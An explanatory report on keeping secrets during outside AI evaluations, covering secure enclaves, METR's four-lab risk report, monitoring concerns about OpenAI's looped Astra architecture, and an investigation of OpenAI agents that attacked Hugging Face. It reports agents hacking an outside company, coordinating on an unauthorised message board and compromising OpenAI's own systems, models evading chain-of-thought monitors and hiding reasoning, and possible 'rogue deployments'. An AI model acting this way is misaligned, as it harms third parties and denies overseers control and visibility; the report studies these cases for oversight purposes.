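A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer chip that encrypts everything in its working memory, so that even the company that owns the computer shouldn't be able to read it. Two organisations can use an enclave to run a test together without showing each other their inputs. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, compare this to two millionaires who want to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each types a number into a sealed machine, which shows who is richer and then erases both numbers.

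For an AI model, the process works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the test. Either can supply a fake version of its model or questions in the same format, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
2. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a cloud company's computers. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. The chip computes a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on. This check is called attestation.
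4. Both sides send their code and secret material over encrypted connections. Each can read the other's code, except for passages the owner has blacked out. A checking program confirms that the hidden passages use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the evaluator's questions through the developer's model.
6. The enclave sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should get them, and then shuts down and erases the rest.

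Both sides still have to trust the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer, which Trask and colleagues say would have to collude to break the protection. But a determined attacker with access to the building could break it without their collusion. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD chips by tapping the server's memory.

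*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial between a developer and an evaluator, which OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, ran in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Creating and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer with a secret architecture wouldn't accept.

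In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind trials with a company's private model, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see their questions or the model's answers.

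The trials were a better test of whether evaluators could hide their questions than of whether Google could hide its model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had been on sale for about a year, and its weights never left Google because it ran on Google's own cloud. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers, so they learned how the model behaved, just as they would have through an ordinary API. Google's engineers couldn't rewrite all of the model's secret code to use only approved, publicly readable operations. AVERI accepted this, which kept Google's architecture private but gave AVERI a weaker guarantee that the code wasn't copying its questions. Google also ran the service that signed and verified the attestation.

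Reading a model's internal activity in an enclave is harder. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to read this activity to uncover hidden risks. In 2026 Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Tlaie now works, tried doing so in an enclave with GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters. The model ran across eight Nvidia H200 chips, and the evaluators used vllm-lens, an open tool from UK AISI that copies a model's activations as it runs.

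McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, explain why copying out the activations slowed the model down. Normally the software records the long series of instructions for writing one token and lets the graphics chip replay the recording. To copy the activations, it has to stop using recordings and send the instructions one at a time from the computer's main processor. The enclave must encrypt everything that passes between the two chips, so the extra traffic takes longer inside it. In one set of timings, a normal run took 0.445 seconds outside the enclave and 0.494 inside, 11 per cent longer. With the activations copied out, a run took 1.567 seconds outside and 2.168 inside, 38 per cent longer.

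The percentages understate the total slowdown. Copying the activations made the model about three and a half times slower even on ordinary hardware, and copying them in an enclave took nearly five times as long as a normal run. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could remove some of the overhead. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves, so they have a commercial reason to present the trial as a success, but they explained the slowdown in detail.

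| Trial | Model and hardware | Who took part | Overhead from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot | GPT-2, Nvidia H100 | OpenMined, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic | Not measured; the team cited a figure of under 5% |
| Google DeepMind pilots, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one H100 | AVERI, MLCommons, Singapore's institute, OpenMined | Not measured; the team cited Nvidia's figure of under 5% |
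| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, eight H200s | Pour Demain and Tinfoil | 6.7% in normal use, 33.4% when copying out activations |

*OpenPcc* (2026) reports tests of a research prototype running a much smaller model, Llama-3 8B, on an H100. The prototype's security software delayed each request by less than 10% of the model's own computing time, not counting any slowdown from the protected hardware itself.

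The computing overhead is therefore modest when evaluators only need answers, and most of the delay comes from people. If approving each change to a test took as long as it did in the 2024 pilot, 20 changes would take about nine hours. In 2026, Trask and colleagues also named legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require everyone to be online at the same time.

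An enclave also protects only what happens inside it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* says its design protects a model only while it is running and does not cover a badly protected backup of the weights elsewhere. An enclave can't hide anything the agreed results reveal, either. An evaluator that receives raw chains of thought can copy them, and one that receives enough log-probabilities can work out the model's width.

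### Which leaks each measure can stop

| Measure | What it stops or makes harder | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Working for one developer at a time | Carrying news between rivals in the same weeks | Taking know-how to the next client |
| Waiting period before joining a rival | Leaks of release dates and test results | Leaks of methods that stay valuable after the wait |
| Ban on shares in any developer | Leaking to raise a share price | Accidents, or leaking in the hope of a job |
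| Developer's staff watching | Photographs, and reading files outside the scope | Remembering what was in the permitted files |
| Company hardware | Copying files, or losing them when hackers attack the evaluator | Photographs and memory |
| On-site reading rooms | Copying or photographing documents | Memorising a short idea |
| Need-to-know limits | Leaks by people who don't need the information | Leaks by those who do |
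| Activity logs | Copying in bulk without anyone noticing | Conversations |
| Interfaces with chosen outputs | Theft of weights and raw internal data | Deductions from many outputs, and leaks of test results |
| Secure enclaves | Theft of weights, and exposure of the evaluator's tests | Leaks of the agreed results, or of what staff say in interviews |
| Withholding architecture | Almost any leak of the architecture by an evaluator | Leaks of everything else, and deductions from other records |

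In the earlier example, an evaluator learns that a developer gave up on a training method after three months. If they read this on a company laptop in a locked room and copy nothing, the logs record only that they opened a document they were allowed to read. Every technical measure has worked, and only a rule about where the evaluator works next can still help prevent a leak.

Those rules reduce the time experts can spend testing. Suppose 30 people can do this work, each placement lasts four months, like Apollo's at OpenAI, and everyone must then wait six months before working with a rival. If people move to a different developer each time, they work four months out of every ten, so on average only 12 are working at once. They could avoid the wait by returning to the same developer, but then they would depend on it for work, which independence rules are supposed to prevent.

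Developers could reserve the strictest rules for the few people who see training methods. Someone who has only sent prompts to a finished model through an API knows little that will matter after its release, so a long wait would waste their time.

### One evaluator and four rivals

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered 16 February to 16 March, is the best public example of one evaluator holding several rivals' secrets at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and answered detailed questionnaires about the models' abilities and how the companies used and monitored AI internally, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the report.

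METR hired outside lawyers to help negotiate the agreements, according to the firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). Each company approved what METR disclosed about it. According to URIBurner, any company could also have withdrawn before publication without anyone being told, and METR would then have treated it as if it had never taken part. This stopped competitors from drawing conclusions from a withdrawal, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

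METR says its researchers could see a model's answers only if they were working on its evaluation. Staff also used the codenames of unreleased models to refer to their makers, saying "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knew the company. For each evaluation, METR made a secret copy of its testing code so that changes to the code wouldn't show other staff what the team was working on. It began the names of documents and Slack channels with one of its six confidentiality levels.

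METR sometimes withheld findings from its own staff. Anthropic received the full 26-page report on METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems, but METR shared a redacted version with only some of its own employees (METR, 2026). Most staff who later worked with other developers therefore wouldn't have known exactly where Anthropic's weaknesses were. METR published more of the findings in May.

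Separation like this can't be complete in a report about a whole industry, because somebody has to compare the companies. The comparison can also leak information. If METR had written that two of the four companies failed to monitor some of their AI agents, a company that knew it was one of the two would have learned that exactly one of its three rivals had the same problem. METR's main conclusion was too general for this kind of deduction. It was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without people knowing.

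Publishing late also helped. The report came out 64 days after the assessment period ended, longer than the seven weeks that a typical model leads Epoch AI's index. By then, none of the models the companies had shared was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). Readers could therefore learn very little that was still useful about how good the companies' hidden models had been.

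No leak from the project is publicly known, and three of the four companies have worked with METR since. But the descriptions of its precautions come from METR and people who worked for it. METR does have a SOC 2 Type I security certificate, which shows that an outside auditor found its controls suitably designed on a particular date. The more demanding Type II certificate would show that the controls had worked over a period of months.

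The main danger in one evaluator holding four rivals' secrets may be that a single break-in could expose them all. In early May, while METR was finishing the report, hackers searched its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an intruder who reached the private reports could have learned about all four developers. Assigning a different evaluator to each developer would limit the damage from such an attack, but then no evaluator could have compared the four.

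## What does secrecy cost the tests themselves?

Some protections barely hinder an evaluator, who can test a model about as well on a company laptop as on their own. Other protections remove evidence the evaluator needs. Anthropic, for example, keeps its models' architecture from METR, and the architecture can affect whether anyone can supervise a model properly. In such cases, the developer can't protect its trade secret without also hiding evidence about risk.

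### When the secret is the evidence

For example, part of OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, or looped transformers, according to Fortune (2026). This reduces the computing power each prompt needs, which is valuable when business customers are complaining about the cost of the best models. But the technique also means that the model leaves some of its reasoning out of its chain of thought.

An ordinary language model sends its work through a stack of layers, one after another, before it writes a token. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the stack has room for, the model has to write something down and go through the stack again, and a monitor can read what it wrote. A looped model can go back through some of the layers before it writes anything. If it has L layers and runs k of them r times, it can take this many steps before the next token, counting each layer as one step:

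depth = L + (r − 1) × k

Suppose a problem needs 600 consecutive steps and each layer of a model does one step. An ordinary model with 100 layers needs six passes, so it has to write at least five intermediate results before the answer. If the same model runs 50 of its layers five times, its depth is 300, so it needs only two passes, and a monitor might see one intermediate result instead of five. This is only a sketch, because real layers each do more than one step and models usually write far more than they have to.

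Experts disagreed about how much Astra's recurrent architecture matters. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warned that the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", Tech Brew reported. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, pointed out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that making a model bigger also hides more of its computation. He thought the reporters who broke the story might have misunderstood the technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then publicly clarified how much Astra's design could hide. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* concludes that this eased the worst fears, and that OpenAI probably limited the looping to keep Astra from being much deeper than existing models. OpenAI has also acknowledged that models of Astra's class could evade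 its chain-of-thought monitors when testers instructed them to, though it found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall.

An outside evaluator could help settle this dispute, but only with some knowledge of the design. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make to continue safely. One is that the developer would detect a model's reasoning about subverting it. A developer can't properly support that claim while refusing to say how much reasoning its architecture can hide.

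The developer may not have to reveal the whole design, however. Redwood Research has proposed that companies publish how far their architectures allow unwritten reasoning, and has developed a way to estimate this. The estimate builds on opaque serial depth, a measure from Google DeepMind researchers that is roughly what the formula above calculates. The looped model in the example would have a reported depth of 300, as would an ordinary model with 300 layers, so a rival couldn't tell from the number which design the developer had used. The rival would still learn that someone could run a model that deep, but this reveals much less than the design itself would.

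Training methods are harder to reduce to a number. If a model misbehaves because of how its developer rewarded it, explaining the misbehavior means describing the training method. Outside researchers ran into this problem when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate how its agents came to attack Hugging Face earlier that month. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

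The team's main evidence was a message board that the agents had set up without permission, along with transcripts of individual agents' actions and raw chains of thought. The transcripts were so long that the team used AI agents to read most of them, which meant its progress also depended on how many tokens OpenAI let it use.

| Visit | Transcripts | Token limit per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285, which OpenAI selected | 40 million |
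| 5–6 August | The same set | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196, partly overlapping with the first | 400 million |

OpenAI had chosen the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of the vulnerabilities the agents used. It chose the later set with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Together the two sets came to about 1,300, so on the first two visits the team had less than a quarter of what it eventually read.

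Without the missing transcripts, the team mistook "PHASEONE", a term it had seen on the message board, for a stage in one of the agents' group projects. It learned only on the third visit that PHASEONE was an agent's name, and that a later agent using the name had helped to organise hundreds of others. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, the published account might have missed one of the main organisers. OpenAI didn't have to invite the team back, and METR called it very forthcoming. But the team got the fuller data because it had pointed out the gaps in its own drafts, which an evaluator on a tighter schedule might not have had time to do.

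The agreement also limited what the team could ask. METR had published a proposal the day before on what outsiders should investigate after such an incident. According to The Decoder's summary, a full investigation would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs if possible and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

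OpenAI and the team settled on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the hacking benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their behaviour. The list left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also covered events only up to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose that date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then, but it has also said that agents kept compromising its own systems afterwards. Secrecy may be one reason the list left out the other questions, but OpenAI was still investigating the incident, so lack of time may be another.

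Intellectual property was the stated reason for several redactions:

- The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the authors paraphrased others.
- OpenAI removed some figures about the length of the transcripts.
- It removed part of one agent's name, which METR replaced with "[big]".
- It removed some of the context about how it had trained and used the main model, a research version responsible for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack.

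Readers lose almost nothing from the missing part of the name. The paraphrases matter more, because whether an agent meant to deceive someone can depend on its exact words, and in places the authors weren't sure what the original meant. The redaction about training is the most serious. One OpenAI researcher told the team that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many of them followed requests on the message board. METR published that remark, but investigating it was outside the team's remit, and the public has no way to check the explanation.

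Some gaps had causes other than secrecy. The team couldn't question the main model, but OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The AI agents that read the transcripts made mistakes, some of which the team took a while to notice, and full disclosure from OpenAI probably wouldn't have prevented all of them. With more time, people could have checked more of the work.

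At the top of the report, the authors state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers would otherwise have had to guess, but a footnote makes the statement harder to rely on. The authors write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their findings.

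Few evaluators have admitted to this kind of pressure so plainly, and the authors could have left the footnote out. But they didn't specify which passages would have read differently without the pressure. A reader can trust that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and still wonder whether the authors would have been harsher on a company they didn't expect to work with again.

### What evaluators are asking for

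Three weeks after METR published the report, evaluators and academics set out the terms they wanted in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association of evaluation groups. More than 200 researchers had signed by October, according to Reuters, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories asked for at least the following:

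- Evaluators should control what they write. Developers shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer should host several evaluation groups with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, their evidence and the terms of their access, and to speak directly to the company's board. Developers could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a time-limited process.
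- Developers shouldn't sue evaluators or cut off their funding for unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees. The only exceptions should be for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The last request goes further than any arrangement developers have announced. It makes no exception for architecture, so METR would see what Anthropic now withholds, and Anthropic could then ask METR to keep it out of the report. Evaluators could judge whether a design hid too much of a model's reasoning. But more people would know the design, and they would still remember it after the report was redacted. The signatories also don't say whether the time limit only restricts how long a developer can spend on redactions or means that the redacted passages must eventually become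 public.

METR and Apollo have made their own proposals. METR suggested in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code, including training code, and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, found that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's first assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

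Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims that developers make, and report the results publicly. This helps protect secrets, because the evaluator can publish a verdict without describing all the evidence. But a developer can avoid an awkward subject, such as whether its training rewards dishonesty, by making no claim about it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI reduces this problem by fixing the four claims in advance.

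Some critics think the letter doesn't go far enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry, through their donors and through people who move between organisations, to be meaningfully independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he criticised AEF-1, the forum's voluntary standard, for overlooking pending job offers and being unable to deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. He also found that it requires evaluators to disclose when a competitor owns part of them but doesn't expressly prevent a competitor from controlling them.

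That last gap matters for leaks as well as independence, because a rival that controlled an evaluator could learn what the evaluator knew about other developers' unreleased models. The letter is stricter than the standard here, since it rules out ownership or control by any leading AI company. But neither can do much about the worry METR described in its footnote, because even an evaluator with no shares, job offers or payment from developers still needs an invitation from them.

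### The developers' reply

Developers argue that evaluators would get less access without these protections, because a company would show less to an evaluator it expected to publish everything. Reuters reports that OpenAI has said developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that assessors should control their findings while developers protect sensitive information.

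The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this. The team read about 1,300 raw transcripts and could quote 30 passages. It could tell the public more on those terms than if OpenAI had shown it only 30 transcripts and let it publish them all. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) makes the related argument that outside evaluation can work well only if it protects both sides, since evaluators also have secrets, such as their test questions. The METR and Redwood researchers worried about deterring invitations, so they evidently believe developers would respond to harsh treatment by shutting people out.

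The argument justifies limits on what an evaluator publishes much better than limits on what it investigates. OpenAI could have let the team study how the behaviour arose in training and then redacted the details, as it did with other information about the model. The team would then have known the cause and could at least have said whether it looked serious or easy to fix. The remaining risk would have been a team member telling a rival, which no evaluator is publicly known to have done.

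The warning also matters only because developers can refuse to be tested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another group that studies AI abilities, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. If the law required tests of a certain depth, a company couldn't respond to more criticism by giving less access, although it might still hand over only what the law listed.

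### Telling a secret from an excuse

Anthropic and OpenAI may both be heading for very large share sales, so they have a commercial reason to hide bad results as well as real secrets. Redactions look the same to outsiders in either case, though a careful reader has a few clues to what was removed.

A company's claim that a hidden passage contains a trade secret is weak if the passage describes how a released model behaves, rather than how the company built it, because rivals can observe that behaviour for themselves. A company that publishes its score on an honesty test when the score is good also can't plausibly call the score confidential when it falls. If the company objects even to a vaguer wording, such as "training contributed to this behaviour", it is probably protecting something other than the method.

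The case for capping quotations in the Hugging Face report is mixed. OpenAI had good reason to be careful with raw chains of thought, because competitors can train on them, and it accepted paraphrases. But the s1 team trained on 1,000 complete, carefully chosen examples, so raising the cap from 30 short passages to 100 would hardly have helped a rival train a model. OpenAI may have feared that the wording itself would reveal something about its training. METR reports only that the reason was intellectual property.

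Categories agreed in advance, like those in METR's arrangement with Anthropic, prevent a developer from inventing a new kind of secret after it sees a bad result. They work best when they are narrow. The researchers' letter uses the term "intellectual property", which would have covered every redaction OpenAI made on those grounds in the Hugging Face report, including the one about training. The letter's list therefore wouldn't have changed the outcome unless someone had ruled that the intellectual property interest wasn't critical. Apollo's agreement instead prevents OpenAI from redacting something merely because it is unfavourable. That is the right principle, but it depends on the company's motive, which outsiders can't see, so a category is easier to check. Either rule would be stronger with a short list of things that can never be confidential, such as the fact that a model deceived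 its users.

When an evaluator has the right to criticise redactions in public, readers get an informed opinion about something they can't see. Apollo Research calls its version of this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its pilot at OpenAI. The right's value depends on how willing the evaluator is to use it. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 redactions hide a bad result and no real secret. If the evaluator objects to all 20, readers can trust the other 80. If it objects to only half of them, because it wants the developer to invite it back, then 10 of the 90 redactions it accepts are still abuses, or 11 per cent. If it objects to one in ten, the figure is 18 of 98, or 18 per cent. That is close to the original 20 per cent, so readers learn almost nothing from its silence. These numbers are invented, but they show why METR's footnote matters. Some agreements don't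 include the right at all, such as the one under which METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring systems that summer.

A neutral person could read both the redacted and unredacted versions and check whether each redaction hides what the developer says it hides, and whether it hides a safety finding. Apollo Research has described a similar role for outside evaluators, who could read a developer's sensitive records and report only their conclusion. METR did something close to this when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions in early 2026, but it also wanted to keep working with Anthropic. A neutral reader should be someone who never tests models and doesn't depend on the developer for future work, perhaps paid from a fund shared by several developers.

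Adding a reader to a team of 12 would increase the risk of a leak only slightly. At the invented rate of one leak per 200 people a year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would rise from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. Finding the right person would be harder, because they would have to know enough about training methods to tell which ones rivals already use. Most people with that knowledge work for a developer or an evaluator. The developer would also need to have no veto over the choice.

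Even a good neutral reader would see only what reached the report. Such a reader could have judged whether OpenAI was right to redact its account of how it trained the main model, but couldn't have added a question about training to the seven that OpenAI and the team had agreed on. Publishing the questions an evaluator asked to investigate alongside those the developer accepted would reveal such limits. METR's report comes fairly close to this, because it lists the topics in METR's earlier proposal that the investigation didn't cover.

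### Whether employees will talk

Conversations with staff can partly make up for limits on documents. During the Hugging Face investigation, the team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found many of them forthcoming. One made the remark about training agents to collaborate. Several others said that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI had said in a conference talk that agents were using such boards in training, but the staff's comments suggested a general tendency, which was outside the team's remit.

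Staff may have become less forthcoming since the October dismissals. Mikita Balesni wrote that his former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed his account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would keep working closely with safety organisations.

Balesni has a grievance against OpenAI, and nobody has named the colleagues or said how many there are. But signing contracts with evaluators doesn't answer the complaint, because a contract can give an evaluator access without making anyone at the company feel safe to talk.

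Some of the safeguards against leaks may make this worse. During the monitoring exercise, escorts accompanied METR's and Redwood's researchers whenever they were on site at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times. An employee with doubts about a safety decision is unlikely to raise them in front of a colleague. In Apollo's pilot, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although UA.News reported that Apollo can suggest candidates. OpenAI can reasonably want to keep outsiders from asking employees about unrelated secrets. But evaluators most need to meet the people who have already complained about a problem, and a company might leave them off the list without explicitly intending to hide anything.

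Evaluators could measure this without exposing anyone. Apollo could publish how many employees it asked to interview, how many of them OpenAI approved, and how many agreed to talk. Balesni's warning would look much stronger if nine researchers spoke freely to a team that had six days in the summer, but Apollo's six people found only a few willing to do so in four months.

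## How do other inspection systems keep companies' secrets?

Other industries have let outsiders see company secrets for decades, while AI developers and evaluators are arguing over redactions, waiting periods and watched interviews for the first time. Auditors read a company's forecasts before its shareholders do, bank examiners have desks inside the largest banks, drug reviewers study manufacturing processes, and weapons inspectors walk through chemical plants. Brundage and colleagues cite examples like these, including financial auditors and product-testing laboratories, to argue that AI companies could open up safely too. All of these systems have had leaks or disputes over secrecy, and courts and regulators have documented several in detail.

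### Auditors with competing clients

Companies listed on US exchanges must have an independent auditor check their accounts every year. Under the profession's code of conduct, the auditor may not reveal a client's confidential information without the client's consent. Clients can sue an auditor who does, and state boards can withdraw the auditor's licence. In a leading case, the payroll company Consolidata successfully sued its accountants, Alexander Grant, for warning other clients that the company was in financial trouble.

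Four firms audit most large companies, so competitors often have to share one. Some have tried to avoid this. In 1989 Coca-Cola's auditor merged with PepsiCo's to form Ernst & Young. The new firm dropped PepsiCo, reportedly under pressure from Coca-Cola, according to *The Impact of Trade Secrets Law on Auditor Sharing Among Peer Companies* (Zhao, 2021). That year Chrysler's treasurer worried about secrets "lying just a few files away from papers of their archrivals".

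It is hard to tell how common this worry is from which rivals share an auditor. Rivals may choose the same firm because it knows their industry, or different firms for reasons unrelated to leaks. According to Zhao, the accounting researcher Daniel Aobdia (2015) dealt with this problem by looking for outside events that changed how much a leak would hurt a company, or that changed a company's auditor without the company choosing to switch.

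| Event | Why it was useful | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Three mergers of large audit firms, in 1989 and 1998 | Some companies suddenly had the same auditor as a rival | Those companies were more likely to change auditor |
| Cuts in US import tariffs, 1989 to 2005 | Tougher competition made leaks more costly | The chance that two rivals shared an auditor fell by about two percentage points, against an average of 19 per cent |
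| Weaker enforcement of non-compete agreements in Texas, 1994 | Employees could carry secrets to rivals more easily, so a leak through an auditor mattered less | The chance of sharing rose by about one point, against an average of 22 per cent |
| Collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, 2002 | Companies that had shared an auditor lost it | Their business decisions became less alike |

In the tariff result, sharing fell by about a tenth, so most rivals that would have shared an auditor still did. Aobdia considered whether companies under pressure from imports were renegotiating all their contracts, but found no sign that they changed auditors more often. Rivals might also avoid sharing an auditor so that nobody suspects them of colluding, rather than to protect secrets.

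The Andersen result is the most relevant to AI because it bears on whether information moved, not just whether clients feared it would. Aobdia's doctoral dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, found that companies with the same auditor were more alike in their investment, research, advertising and overhead spending. After Andersen collapsed, its former clients became less alike, and this was about as true of pairs that moved to the same new auditor as of pairs that moved to different ones. Aobdia suggests that Andersen's staff had scattered to different offices, which broke the personal connections that carried the information. If he is right, the knowledge was held more by particular people than in the firm's files.

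This knowledge can spread without anyone breaking the rules, because accountants don't treat general knowledge gained from a client as confidential and can pass it on as best practice. Aobdia found few public examples of leaks between audit clients after Consolidata, so auditing, like AI evaluation, has a nearly clean public record. But there are statistical signs that knowledge still spreads between audit clients.

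An auditor might help one client learn from another without revealing a secret. *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?* (Tian, Yan and Zuo, 2026) examines 162,483 pairs of US companies from 2000 to 2018. Companies that used the same local audit office cited each other's patents 6.6 per cent more often than similar pairs that didn't. Among pairs that came to share an office only because the audit firm Andersen collapsed, citations rose by 6.0 per cent, but only after the new auditors had time to get to know their clients.

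Because patents are public, Tian and colleagues think the auditors were helping clients recognise which published inventions were worth building on, not leaking technical details. An AI evaluator could do the same. Researchers publish many training methods, but few work well at full scale. An evaluator who had seen which ones a leading developer used could help a rival a great deal just by recommending the right paper.

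Auditing also offers evidence on whether rivals need separate organisations or only separate people. Kang, Lennox and Pandey (2020) found in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* that rivals were less likely to share an audit partner, the senior accountant who leads an audit, when a leak would do them more harm. The same concern didn't stop them from sharing an audit office. When companies weren't worried about leaks, sharing a partner seemed to bring lower fees and fewer accounting errors.

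That supports a rule under which METR could test several developers as long as different people did the work. But the clients may be too relaxed, because Tian and colleagues found their effect among clients of the same office, where Kang and colleagues found that clients weren't worried. Companies with more to lose also behave differently. Zhao studied what happened when state courts began to let employers stop staff from joining a rival on the ground that they would inevitably disclose trade secrets there. Secrets were then less likely to leak through job moves, which made a leak through an auditor more damaging by comparison. On average, competitors didn't change how often they shared an audit office, but those with trade secrets shared one less often.

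However, some pairs of companies with trade secrets became more likely to share an office, including pairs in which both companies had industry or accounting experts on their audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the audit. Zhao suggests that such experts can give an auditor what it needs without revealing more than necessary. Pairs in which both companies used the largest audit firms also became more likely to share an office. Zhao thinks they trusted these firms because a large firm has a reputation to protect and enough money to pay if it loses a lawsuit. A small nonprofit evaluator may care just as much about its reputation, but a developer that lost a billion-dollar secret through one couldn't expect to recover much.

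A company might choose an auditor because of what the auditor learned at a competitor. Kleppe (2020), in *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance*, set out to test whether companies benefit from hiring an auditor that a competitor recently dismissed, and noted that there was little evidence on whether auditors pass on operational information. A developer could, for the same reason, hire an evaluator that had just finished work at a rival.

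Auditors have also leaked secrets deliberately. Scott London, a senior partner at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, admitted in 2013 that he had given a friend clients' unpublished results to trade on. A judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG hired former board staff and used confidential lists leaked from the board to find out which of its audits were about to be inspected. KPMG paid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $50 million in 2019, in a settlement that also covered cheating on training exams. An equivalent body for AI would know which evaluators were working for which developers, and that information alone can reveal that a release is coming.

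### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic has cited bank supervision as a model for embedded evaluators. Two federal regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, keep teams of examiners at the largest US banks all year. The examiners read internal reports, question staff and can demand almost any record, and the bank can't refuse. Federal law also lets a bank show examiners its lawyers' advice without losing the right to keep that advice from everyone else. Anthropic withholds legally privileged documents from METR, and a similar law for AI would remove one good reason for doing so.

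Bank examiners' reports, ratings and much of what goes into them count as confidential supervisory information. Under Federal Reserve rules, this information belongs to the Fed, not the bank. A bank can show it to its own directors and staff, and under certain conditions to its outside lawyers and auditors, but it can't publish its own rating. A senior examiner must wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a job with a bank they supervised.

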